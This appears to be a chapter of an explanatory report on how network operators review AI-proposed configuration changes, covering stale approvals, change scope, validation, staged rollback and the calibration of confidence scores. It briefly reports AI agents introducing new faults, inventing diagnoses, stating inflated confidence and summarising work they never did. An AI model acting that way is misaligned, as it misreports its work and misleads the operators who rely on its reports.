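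Labels are useful only if nobody has altered them. *Applying COSE Signatures for YANG Data Provenance* (Lopez, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) defines digital signatures that let a recipient verify the origin and integrity of network data even after the data have passed through other systems. A valid signature on the 14:02 reading would prove that it came from the right router unchanged, but the reading could still be out of date, or wrong because of a faulty sensor.

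### An outdated plan at AWS

*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a large outage in October 2025. The outage shows what can happen when software checks that a change is current and then takes too long to apply it. Customers' software finds DynamoDB, an AWS database service, through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

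Two kinds of program keep the DNS records for DynamoDB up to date. A Planner monitors the servers that distribute incoming traffic and regularly writes a new plan listing the ones to use. Three Enactors, each in a separate location, apply the plans independently so that one can continue if another fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of DNS entries.

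On 19 October, one Enactor had unusually long delays and had to retry several entries. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every entry. The delayed Enactor then reached the region's main DynamoDB entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was out of date by then.

Meanwhile, the second Enactor had begun deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that had just become active again. This removed every address from the main entry and left the system in an inconsistent state. No Enactor could apply further plans, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

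New connections to DynamoDB in the region failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. AWS restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., but the failure had spread to other services, and some customers had problems until the following afternoon. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

The outage involved neither an AI recommendation nor a human approval, so it is not evidence about how well either works. The old plan also caused only part of the damage. The deletion emptied the entry, and old addresses would probably have served customers better than none. The outage is relevant to operator review because the system checked the plan only once, before a delay. The delay at AWS was so unusual that the fault had gone unnoticed, but a wait of several minutes is normal in operator review. The system could have refused the old plan if each Enactor had compared the plans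 again as part of every update.

### Tying an approval to the reviewed state

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents may do, notes that an approval "can be authentic yet stale", meaning that the right person gave it but the situation has since changed. Network companies can guard against this by giving approvals an expiry time, checking the configuration version, and retesting the conditions just before execution.

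*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) combines all three for factory equipment. In its example, an AI planner proposes restarting a conveyor belt and waits for an operator to confirm. Meanwhile, the operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed, but carrying it out would now be a mistake. Each command in the proposed system therefore includes how long it stays valid and which conditions it relies on.

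An expiry time is the easiest of the three to add. For the 14:10 request, the 90% limit gives an expiry time of 14:07, so the system should have taken a new reading instead of sending the request. The clock has to start at the measurement, because starting it at the approval would leave out the ten minutes spent waiting for review. D'Agati and colleagues describe earlier work by Shraga and others that uses the safety margin and the recent volatility of the data to estimate how long an approval stays valid, much like the division of room by rate above. But an expiry time cannot catch a sudden change, such as an operator pausing a line a millisecond after the decision, when all the data are still fresh.

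A version check catches changes to the configuration regardless of how much time has passed. *Transaction ID Mechanism for NETCONF* (Lindblad, 2025) describes one for network devices. The device attaches a tag to its configuration and changes the tag with every edit. The management system notes the tag when it reads the configuration and sends it back with the proposed change. If the tags differ, someone has edited the configuration in between, and the device rejects the change. The document was still a working-group draft in October 2025. RESTCONF, a related protocol, already has a similar check, and several vendors have built their own incompatible versions.

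Lindblad's tags exclude operational data by design. In the example, the load could rise from 55 to 75 Gb/s without altering any tag, and the device would still accept the proposed change. The check also depends on how much of the configuration each tag covers. When D'Agati and colleagues used one version number for everything, unrelated updates cancelled valid commands, in the worst case all of them. In the same tests, they avoided this by limiting version numbers to the data that a command relied on, although values that change continuously could still cause false cancellations. Lindblad requires a tag for the whole configuration and leaves finer ones optional. On a router that several teams configure, using only a single tag could send many sound proposals back for review.

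Because the load is changing, the conditions need to be tested again when the operator approves the reroute at 14:20. The newest reading, from 14:17, shows 70 Gb/s. When the change takes effect at 14:22, that reading will be 5 minutes old, whereas the data would have been 20 minutes old without the new test. At the current rate, the load will grow by another 5 Gb/s in those 5 minutes. The reroute adds 30 Gb/s and the limit is 90 Gb/s, so the test should require a reading of no more than 90 − 30 − 5 = 55 Gb/s. The path fails the test, and the reroute does not go ahead.

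Where a test runs also matters. In the factory experiments, a test against a copy of the equipment's state always left a gap. It missed a pause that came between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state closed the gap. The experiments used prototypes with software controllers, and D'Agati and colleagues do not claim that the prototypes certify safety.

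A gap of 100 milliseconds hardly matters for network load when readings arrive every five minutes. It matters more for configuration, because two systems may edit the same router at nearly the same time. It would be sensible for each router to check its own configuration version and for the management system to test the load along the whole path, which no single router can see.

When a test fails, the proposal should return to the operator with the new figures. The system should not reduce the 30 Gb/s and proceed, because nobody approved that change. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* likewise rules out substituting a different effect after review, and calls for each approval to work only once, so the approval from 14:20 could not authorise the same reroute the next day. The operator could still choose to move only the 5 Gb/s of file backups. That change needs a reading of at most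 80 Gb/s on the path through Z, so it passes at 70 Gb/s.

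## Checking the scope: what the change affects and whether it can be undone

The 14:10 request lists two routers, X1 in city X and Y1 in city Y, and shows one changed line. The line makes a router prefer the path through Z for part of its traffic to Y. Both routers get this line from a template, a block of configuration that the company writes once and its management software copies to many devices. This template serves 40 routers, so approving the request changes all of them.

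The line has no effect on 30 of the 38 routers that the request doesn't name, because they have no path through Z. The other eight each move 4 Gb/s from other links to the link between Z and Y. Even if the load on that link really is 55 Gb/s, the total after the change is 55 + 30 + (8 × 4) = 117 Gb/s, more than the 100 Gb/s it can carry. The table in the request shows 85 Gb/s because it counts only X1 and Y1.

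### Direct and indirect scope

The direct scope of a change is the set of devices whose configuration it edits, here 40 routers. The indirect scope is everything else that behaves differently afterwards. Software can find the direct scope by looking up which devices use the template, so a request should include it. The indirect scope takes more work to find because the effects of a change can spread in several ways.

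A change can spread through the routes that routers pass on to each other. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 231 broken networks. On average, the faults change 0.44% of the configuration lines but 6.3% of the routes. In the worst case, they violate half of the requirements that the network met before. The collection deliberately contains small faults with large effects, so an ordinary edit probably spreads less.

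Services can also depend on each other in ways that don't appear in any router configuration. Suppose the voice platform in Y looks up every number in a database in Z. The reroute doesn't change the database, but if the link between Z and Y is full, the lookups are late and new calls fail, including calls whose own packets still use the direct link.

A change can also use up capacity that another link needs as a backup. If the link between Z and Y has to carry an extra 30 Gb/s when a link from city W fails, it can do so today, because 55 + 30 = 85 Gb/s. After the reroute, even without the template problem, the same failure would bring it to 115 Gb/s, more than it can carry. Nothing will look wrong until the link from W fails, perhaps weeks later, when few people will think of the reroute.

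*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè, 2026) traces the chain of effects from one change. An operator plans to take one interface on a core device out of service. When the interface goes down, a switch loses its preferred link and moves its video traffic to a backup link that already drops many packets, so the video continues in poor quality. The switch's control traffic stops because it has no backup. A second switch, which nobody edited, also loses its control traffic because it reached the same destination through the first.

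Two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Moving 30 Gb/s to the path through Z raises its load from 55 to 85 Gb/s, and moving 20 Gb/s of other traffic there instead raises it to 75 Gb/s. If two operators approve one proposal each, the load reaches 105 Gb/s, which is more than the path can carry. Checking either proposal against the current network would not reveal this problem, so the check has to include changes that are approved but not yet in effect.

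Edits can also mix inside a single router, because some routers keep a draft, called the candidate configuration, that several people and programs can edit. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), the standard for the protocol that Cui and colleagues use, defines a "commit" command that puts the whole draft into service. If a colleague has left a half-finished edit in the draft, approving the reroute also activates that edit, which the operator never saw. The standard therefore advises locking the draft before editing it.

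### A diff of behaviour

Operators usually review a configuration diff, a list of the lines that a change adds, removes or replaces. For the 14:10 request, it contains one line. A behaviour diff compares what happens to traffic before and after the change:

| Traffic | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 Gb/s from X to Y | Uses the direct link | Goes through Z |
| 32 Gb/s from eight other routers to Y | Uses other links | Goes through Z |
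| Test lab in X to the billing server in Y | A filter on the direct link blocks it | Arrives, because the path through Z has no such filter |
| Alarm messages from one of the eight routers to Y | Arrive | A filter in Z drops them |

Only the first row appears in the request. The third row is a security problem that an operator is unlikely to find in the configuration diff, because the change doesn't edit any filter. Conversely, renaming an address list can change hundreds of lines without affecting any traffic, so the number of changed lines is a poor measure of risk.

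Software calculates a behaviour diff by working out where each kind of packet goes under the old and new configurations and listing the differences. To do this, it needs the configuration of every router that could handle the traffic, not only the edited ones. It cannot determine which differences the company wants. The test lab may have a good reason to reach the billing server, and a person familiar with the lab has to decide whether it does.

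For traffic changes, Cui and colleagues include the expected path shift and the possible impact on other classes of traffic in the operator's review. They also use the scope of impact as one factor in a change's risk level, which can help determine who reviews it. Both the review and the risk level depend on how the system calculates the scope. A system that counts only the two routers named in the request would probably rate this change as small.

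### What each validation step can establish

A company can find many of these effects automatically, but the word "validation" covers checks of very different strength.

| Check | What it can establish | What it assumes | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax and schema | The configuration has a valid form | The schema matches the software on the device | Whether the change does anything useful |
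| Access rules | The agent may edit these settings | The rules are correct and current | The effects of a permitted edit |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every packet in a model of the network | The model matches the network | Congestion, short disruptions and properties that nobody stated |
| Simulation or digital twin | What happened in the runs that someone tried | The copy resembles the network and its traffic | Situations that nobody tried |

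Before review, Cui and colleagues require checking only that the configuration has the right form and that the agent has permission. Verification and simulation are optional, so "Validation passed" on an approval screen may mean only that the change passed those two checks.

NETCONF lets a device check a complete configuration before applying it, but how thorough that check is can vary between devices. The specification (Enns) requires only a check for syntax errors, though a device may also report missing parameters or references to things that don't exist. A configuration that refers to a missing port could therefore fail on one vendor's router and pass on another's.

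The access rules follow the *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (NACM), an internet standard also known as RFC 8341 (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018). The rules form an ordered list, and the device applies the first one that matches a request. If no rule matches, the device normally permits reading and refuses changes, which is a sensible default for an AI agent.

NACM has two gaps that matter for scope. First, a permitted edit can create or delete settings that the user has no right to change. For example, when a device can hold only one of two settings, creating one deletes the other. NACM doesn't require permission for such side effects (Bierman and Bjorklund). Second, each router checks only its own data. An agent with the right to change the preference line on all 40 routers passes all 40 checks, and no router checks whether the request covered only two.

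Formal verification is the first step that deals with the behaviour of the whole network. Batfish reads the configuration files, calculates which routes the routers would choose, and checks properties such as "voice traffic from X reaches Y" or "the test lab cannot reach the billing server". Verification covers every packet the model can represent, so it would find a single address that gets past a filter, which a test with a few packets could miss.

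The proof applies to the model, though, and the model can be wrong. According to Hè, programmers wrote Batfish's translation of each vendor's configuration language by hand, and an error there affects every answer without warning. Hè is promoting a rival tool, but Asadli and colleagues, who rely on Batfish, also say that formal network models are limited and sometimes inaccurate. Vendor-specific features are hard to model, and earlier research that Hè cites found that they cause over 30% of production failures.

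Asadli and colleagues add that offline analysis alone cannot diagnose performance problems or short-lived faults. Verification of the 14:10 change could correctly prove that the voice traffic has a route to Y even though 117 Gb/s of traffic competes for 100 Gb/s of capacity. The management software has to calculate the load separately and include the eight routers the request leaves out.

A digital twin is a running copy of the network in software. The closest copies run the router vendors' own software, so they reproduce quirks that a hand-written model leaves out. They are also expensive to build and maintain, and each run covers only one situation. If nobody simulates a failure of the link from W, the lost backup will not show up. A twin that starts from the 14:02 load is also as out of date as the request.

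The operator therefore needs to know what the system checked. A summary such as "Reachability verified for all customers, link loads calculated for 40 routers, no failures simulated" is much more useful than a green tick, because it shows the operator where to start asking questions.

### Repairs that break something else

The study by Asadli and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, measures how often AI systems cause new faults while repairing old ones, and how much verification helps. Its 231 scenarios use the layouts of real networks, with up to 754 devices and 200,000 lines of configuration. Each contains one to eight faults, drawn from 27 types, such as a wrong address or a missing filter entry. The AI system tries to repair the configuration, and Batfish then tests the result against requirements that the network met before the researchers introduced the faults.

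The researchers calculate two scores:

fix score = repaired / (repaired + still broken + newly broken)

regression rate = newly broken / (repaired + still broken + newly broken)

Suppose a fault violates ten requirements. A repair restores six of them, leaves four broken and breaks two others. The fix score is 6/12, or 50%, and the regression rate is 2/12, or about 17%.

Asadli and colleagues tested four models. They first had each model repair the network in a single attempt. They then ran it as an agent that could open individual files, edit them and correct its own edits. For two of the models, they also let the agent run Batfish during the repair. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, had the best results:

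| GPT-5 mini | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent without Batfish, up to 30 steps | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with Batfish, up to 20 steps | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent with Batfish, up to 30 steps | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

In a single attempt, the model broke roughly two requirements for every five it repaired. With Batfish and 30 steps, it broke about one for every 30 it repaired. It also repaired slightly less than without Batfish, possibly because the feedback made its edits more cautious. This is probably a good trade for a live network, since operators already know about the original fault but not about a new one.

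A company shouldn't expect a rate as low as 1.3%, because Batfish gave the agent feedback on the same requirements that the researchers later used for scoring, which they had derived from the correct configuration. Companies rarely have a complete list of what their networks should do. If nobody has written down that the test lab must not reach the billing server, an agent can open that route and still pass every check.

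The remaining regressions are also avoidable, because Batfish could have detected all of them. But the agents used it only two or three times per task, and the software submitted whatever they had when they ran out of steps. A network company can require the final version to pass a check before the operator sees it. Zhang and colleagues likewise separate the part that proposes a change from the controllers, verifiers and authorization that govern its execution, so the AI system doesn't decide whether a check takes place.

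The agents produced better repairs than the same models did in a single attempt, but their diagnoses were generally less accurate. They found a similar share of the real faults but reported more faults that didn't exist. (Three other LLMs graded the diagnoses against the correct answers.) An operator who judges a repair by its diagnosis could therefore reject a good repair or approve a bad one.

GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and current models may well score higher. The study also had no human reviewers. Asadli and colleagues mention approval of high-risk changes only as a possible improvement, so their numbers cover the recommendations an operator would receive but don't measure how well the operator would catch errors in them.

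### Should AI reason about networks or translate them?

In a July 2026 paper from Princeton University, Hè proposes that the LLM should only translate the network's records into logical rules. A solver, a program that derives conclusions from rules by fixed methods, should then work out what a change would do. LLMs are poorly suited to predicting those effects because their errors add up over a long chain of reasoning and the data of a large network don't fit into their input. They are good at translating between formats, however, and software can check a translation.

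Hè's prototype, TypoNet, uses two programs to build the rules. An LLM proposes a rule, such as when a switch uses its backup link, and a second program searches evidence from the network for counterexamples. If it finds one, the LLM must correct the rule, and the process repeats until a complete pass finds none.

On an emulated network of 515 devices, this took three hours, cost $18.60 and produced 128 rules, 121 of them written by the LLM. The finished model matched 97.4% of the network behaviour the researchers had held back for testing. Without the second program, the match fell to 41%. When the researchers inserted 50 wrong rules, the second program caught 48. On a network more than twice as large, 118 of the 128 rules worked unchanged.

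These results support the claim that an LLM can translate a network well if something checks its work, but they are weaker evidence that an LLM shouldn't reason about networks. The solver correctly answered four questions about the switch example, each within 34 milliseconds. The question about the effects of the change required 23 rules across 11 steps. An LLM with the same facts got only the simplest question right, but this was one small example, and the LLM had to answer in a single attempt without tools, which is not how current agents work.

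A larger experiment on locating faults provides a better test. The researchers gave 96 incidents to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than GPT-5 mini, and used the F1 score to measure how well it identified the faulty devices. F1 combines the share of faulty devices the model found with the share of devices it named that were actually faulty. A perfect score is 1.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
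| Alone | 0.672 |
| With the rules in random order | 0.55 |
| With the rules as plain text | 0.710 |
| With the rules and the solver | 0.757 |

Providing the rules as plain text accounts for 0.038 of the total gain of 0.085, or nearly half, and in that version the LLM did all the reasoning itself. The solver adds the other 0.047. In every version, the LLM investigated the incident and gave the answer. The results therefore support giving an LLM checked rules and a solver over removing it from the reasoning.

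Without the solver, the strongest models also reported a fault in almost every one of 40 healthy networks. TypoNet reduced these false alarms by a factor of two to three, but many remained.

All of this took place on emulated networks. A live network changes constantly, and Hè considers an outdated model worse than none because a check against it can confirm something that is no longer true. TypoNet also doesn't yet cover many vendor-specific features, firewalls that remember earlier packets, or congestion. It might have found the test lab's new route to the billing server, but it could not have calculated the overload between Z and Y.

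### Applying the change in stages

No check catches every problem, so a company can limit the damage from a bad change by applying it first to a few devices, called a canary, and watching the result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes this as one of the gates for an agent's changes, along with rollback triggers, which are measurements that cause the system to stop and undo the change.

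In the example, the management software changes X1 and Y1 first, and the load between Z and Y rises to 85 Gb/s. Changing the first of the eight other affected routers raises it to 89 Gb/s, and changing the second raises it to 93 Gb/s, which exceeds the company's 90% limit. If that limit is a stop condition, the rollout stops there with no packet loss. Applying the change to all 40 routers at once would have raised the load to 117 Gb/s.

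A staged rollout works only if the first devices are ones the change affects. If the software had started with the 30 routers that have no path through Z, the first three quarters of the rollout would have gone without a problem. Each stage also has to last longer than the interval between measurements. With readings every five minutes, as in the example, a rollout that adds an affected router every minute could put 105 Gb/s on the link before the first new reading arrives.

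The company should set the stop conditions before the rollout starts, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad measurement. For this change, the conditions could include a voice delay above 20 ms, a load above 90% on any link, and any loss of alarm messages. Measurements from the edited routers alone are not enough, since the damage may appear elsewhere. No stop condition would reveal that W has lost its backup, because the loss has no visible effect until a link fails.

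A staged rollout also temporarily mixes old and new settings. X1 may already send traffic for an address in Y through Z while the router in Z still sends it through X. The packets then go back and forth until they expire, even though the old and new configurations are both correct. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes avoiding such disruptions as harder than finding a new configuration. The order of the stages is therefore part of the change, and the operator should be able to see it.

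### Confirmed commit, and when rollback fails

NETCONF offers a safety mechanism called confirmed commit, which, despite its name, makes a change that still needs confirmation. The device applies the change immediately and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds by default (Enns). If the management system sends a second commit in time, the change stays. The device restores its previous configuration if the timer expires, or if it restarts or loses the management session before the confirmation.

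The rollback timer runs on the device, so it works even if the change has cut the device off. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a guide to the vendor's routers, describes how the automatic rollback then restores access. A "persist" option lets another session confirm the change, which is useful when the operator's connection is unstable. With this option, losing the session does not trigger an immediate rollback, although the timer continues.

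Confirmed commit is optional in the standard, so some devices may not offer it. Where it exists, its value depends on what is checked before the confirmation. Software that confirms as soon as the router answers tests only whether the router is reachable. In the example, the ten-minute window allows time for two new load readings, which would reveal the overload, but it ends before the maintenance at 15:00.

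Rollback can also cause harm. Suppose the reroute takes effect on X1 at 14:22, a colleague adds a filter against an attack at 14:25, and nobody confirms the reroute. At 14:32 the router restores the configuration from before 14:22, which removes the filter. Enns warns of this and strongly recommends locking the configuration. With the lock in place, the colleague would have to wait to add the filter, and that delay may be a problem during an attack.

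The old configuration may also no longer suit the network. After the reroute, the direct link carries 62 Gb/s. If other traffic raises this to 75 Gb/s within the hour, a rollback would return the 30 Gb/s that was moved and put 105 Gb/s on the link. A rollback therefore needs the same checks of current load as the original change, and sometimes a new change is safer.

If a change goes to 40 routers, each one runs its own timer. If 39 receive the confirmation and one does not, only that one returns to the old setting. A restart can also undo a confirmed change, because some devices store a separate configuration that they load when they restart. Unless the management system copies the change there too, it will be lost at the next restart, possibly months later, when operators may have forgotten about it.

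A rollback cannot undo effects outside the configuration. Restoring the old route does not reconnect a dropped emergency call, and restoring the filter does not retrieve any data that someone in the test lab copied from the billing server while the route was open. A request that labels a change "reversible" should therefore specify what the rollback restores, how long it takes and whether it works without a connection to the device.

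### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) lost the ability to reach its own equipment, and its services were down for about six hours. No AI recommendation was involved. Facebook (2021) reported that the outage began with routine maintenance on its backbone, the fibre-optic network that connects its data centres around the world.

A command meant to assess the available capacity of Facebook's backbone instead took down every connection in it. The company's account doesn't specify who or what issued the command. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a Meta engineer, attributes the disruption to configuration changes that such maintenance commands made. Facebook had an audit tool to stop dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, notes that the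 exact command, tool and bug remain uncertain.

A second failure followed from a rule that normally protects users. Facebook's smaller sites run the company's DNS servers. If one of these servers cannot reach the data centres, it treats this as a sign that its own connection is faulty and stops announcing its address to the internet. With the backbone down, all of them did this at once. The servers were still working, but nobody outside could reach them, so apps and browsers could not look up Facebook's addresses.

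The same failure blocked the repair. Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools depended on DNS and no longer worked. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down, and the routers were deliberately hard to modify even with physical access. A timer on each router might have restored the connections without any outside access, but too few details have been published to know whether one could have covered this command.

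Once the backbone was working again, engineers brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. The engineers drew on earlier drills in which they had deliberately disconnected services, data centres and entire regions, although they had never practised losing the whole backbone.

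## Confidence scores, explanations and the layout of evidence

The 14:10 request has a confidence score of 90 out of 100, although the change would break the voice limit, relies on an old reading and reaches 38 routers that the request doesn't name. Cui and colleagues describe such a score, on a scale of 0 to 100 for example, as a reference for how reliable a recommendation is. They don't define what the AI system has to be right about, so a 90 could be the chance that the configuration is valid, that it moves the traffic as planned, or that the company will still want the change an hour later. Their data model stores the score as a whole number from 0 to 255, with no unit and no record of how the system calculated it. They acknowledge in the same document that confidence scores alone "are insufficient for network-management decisions".

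### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. About 90% of proposals with a score of 90 should be right. If only 70% are, the system is overconfident.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a stated probability of 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A system that is right 70% of the time scores 0.25 if it always states 90% and 0.21 if it always states 70%, which is the lowest score it can get by stating the same probability every time.

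The Brier score also depends on how often the system is right. A calibrated system that is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, compared with 0.21 for one that is right 70% of the time. Over many answers, a calibrated system cannot score above 0.25, so a higher score means the system is poorly calibrated.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

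| | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Guessing at random and stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The best models did well, and Claude Opus 4.6 was if anything too cautious on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing, but so could a calibrated model that is right 70% of the time, with a score of 0.21. Good calibration can't explain Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, however. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80 and 100%, and it was far too confident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will improve the scores.

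None of the questions were about networks, and each had one correct answer among four options. Operators have no answer key for a proposed reroute, and the AI system may not have the facts that make the reroute wrong.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are usually right more often when they state higher confidence, but that their confidence changes too little with the difficulty of the question. On one set of questions, when answers were allowed a margin of 20 years, the models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. As the margin narrowed, they moved towards overconfidence. This is a problem for operator review because the requests that still reach a person are mostly the hard ones.

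Small models can be much worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If a network company runs a small model on its own hardware, perhaps to keep its configurations private, its operators could see a confidence score of 95% next to almost every proposal.

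One reason is that the stated number is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training teaches a language model to imitate how people express confidence, but not how often such statements prove correct. Experiments on models' inner workings fit this view. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components. Both teams improved calibration by intervening inside the model, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do.

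The company can still calibrate the score from outside, using its own records. Suppose it has 200 past proposals with a score of 90, and 140 of them proved right. The approval screen should then show "140 of 200" instead of 90. The company needs a lot of data to do this. If it has only 20 such proposals and 18 proved right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. It also has to define "right", for example as no broken limit and no rollback within a day. Proposals that operators rejected have no outcome, so the record is incomplete in a way that more data won't fix. And a record from ordinary days may not hold during an attack, since a model's confidence scores become less reliable when conditions change.

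### Four things that one number hides

Cui and colleagues call for research on how to show operators the model's uncertainty, the uncertainty of its input data, the validation status and the operational impact. Each requires a different response from the operator.

| | In the 14:10 request | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model uncertainty | The LLM may have misread the request or a setting | A second analysis by another method |
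| Data uncertainty | The load on the path through Z dates from 14:02 | A new reading |
| Validation status | The system calculated loads for two of the 40 routers | Calculating them for all 40 |
| Possible harm | Lost calls and an overloaded path | A smaller change |

If the request showed a score of 60, the operator could not tell which of these was the problem. Averaging is worse because it can hide a serious weakness. For example, three ratings of 100 and one of 60 for stale data average 90.

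The draft also lists the confidence score among the factors that determine a change's risk level. An overconfident model could then lower the risk level of its own proposals. A company can prevent this by letting a low score raise the risk level but never letting a high score reduce it.

### When 90% is not enough

Suppose the score is calibrated, so the reroute has a 90% chance of being right. Compared with doing nothing, a good reroute is worth €4,000 and a bad one costs €50,000.

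expected gain = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

expected loss = 0.1 × 50 = 5

Approving such proposals loses 1.4 on average, so the operator should reject this one even though it is probably right. Approval produces an average gain only if the proposal's chance of being right exceeds loss ÷ (gain + loss), which is 50 ÷ 54, or about 92.6%.

Near that threshold, a small calibration error reverses the decision. If the confidence score is 95% when the true figure is 90%, the change appears to gain 1.3 on average when it really loses 1.4.

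A change that moves only file backups might bring a benefit of 3 if it worked and a loss of 5 if it failed. It would need a 62.5% chance of success to justify approval, so a score of 90 would be more than enough. A fixed rule such as "approve anything above 90" is therefore too strict for this change and too lax for the other.

Some people set their own cut-offs for confidence scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had online workers judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's advice. In a sample of their written comments, 90 participants mentioned using the system's confidence, and 27% of those had a cut-off, mostly between 80 and 100%. Using a cut-off may have been reasonable in the experiment, where every mistake counted the same.

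Nobody can put exact figures on the harm and benefit of a reroute, but an operator may not need them. If a recommendation really has a 90% chance of being right, approving it is worthwhile only if the possible harm is less than nine times the benefit. An experienced operator can often judge that without a calculation if the screen shows what the harm would be.

### Why a fluent rationale is not evidence

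Besides the score, Cui and colleagues want each proposal to include a structured rationale naming the factors behind it, such as high delay or a breached service target. For the 14:10 request, an LLM might write: "The direct link exceeds its 90% target. The path through Z has 45 Gb/s to spare, so moving 30 Gb/s restores headroom without affecting customers."

The rationale reads well, but the evidence behind its claims varies widely. The load on the direct link is a measurement. The 45 Gb/s figure was correct at 14:02. The claim about customers has no source, because the AI system had no voice limit to check against. The operator can't see these differences in the wording. The rationale also isn't independent support for the proposal, since the same model produced both.

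A rationale can also misdescribe what the system did. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, give the example of an AI shopping agent whose summary may state that a product meets every condition even though the agent never applied the right filters. They built a tool that uses an LLM to extract the relevant evidence from an agent's log, but only 446 of 532 extracts were valid. Some of the invalid extracts were the LLM's own reasoning, misidentified as web page text.

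In a review, evidence is something the operator can check without relying on the model's account, such as a load reading with its source and time, a Batfish result, or an entry in the maintenance calendar. Software can do part of the checking by comparing every figure in a rationale with the stored telemetry and marking any it can't find.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with about 100 people in each condition. People working alone judged 82% of beer reviews correctly, and the AI system alone judged 84% correctly. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the recommendation, reached 88%, which was not significantly different.

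That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, the explanation made people more likely to follow the recommendation, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved decisions about wrong recommendations, possibly because most of the system's mistakes there were easy for people to spot. Explanations written by a person instead of software were more popular but did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers had recalibrated the confidence figures for the review tasks, so the figures were better than those an LLM typically states.

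An explanation can reduce reliance on wrong advice if it makes the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed people a maze with four possible exits and an AI system's suggestion, which was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

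In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is easier than solving a maze of that size. When the researchers wrote the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions as often as with no explanation. In a further test with only 15 people, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.

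The written path and the drawn path contained the same information, so the difference in results came from the format. For the reroute, a paragraph about spare capacity is like the written path, while a bar showing 117 Gb/s of traffic on a 100 Gb/s link is like the drawn path.

The comparison is imperfect because a maze path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is certain to be right, while a reroute that meets every limit on the screen may still break one that isn't shown. Drawing the route won't reveal the violation. The explanations in the maze experiments were also accurate, in that a wrong answer always came with a visible fault, which isn't guaranteed with an LLM's rationale.

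### Faster checks and false confidence

Two recent studies tested better ways to show what an AI agent did on the web. In one, 14 people checked an agent's answers using either ordinary links to the pages it had visited or an extraction tool, which opened the relevant pages in the state the agent had seen, with filters in place and evidence highlighted. For correctly solved tasks, the tool reduced the average time from 168 to 130 seconds. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but the difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, people using the tool still submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time.

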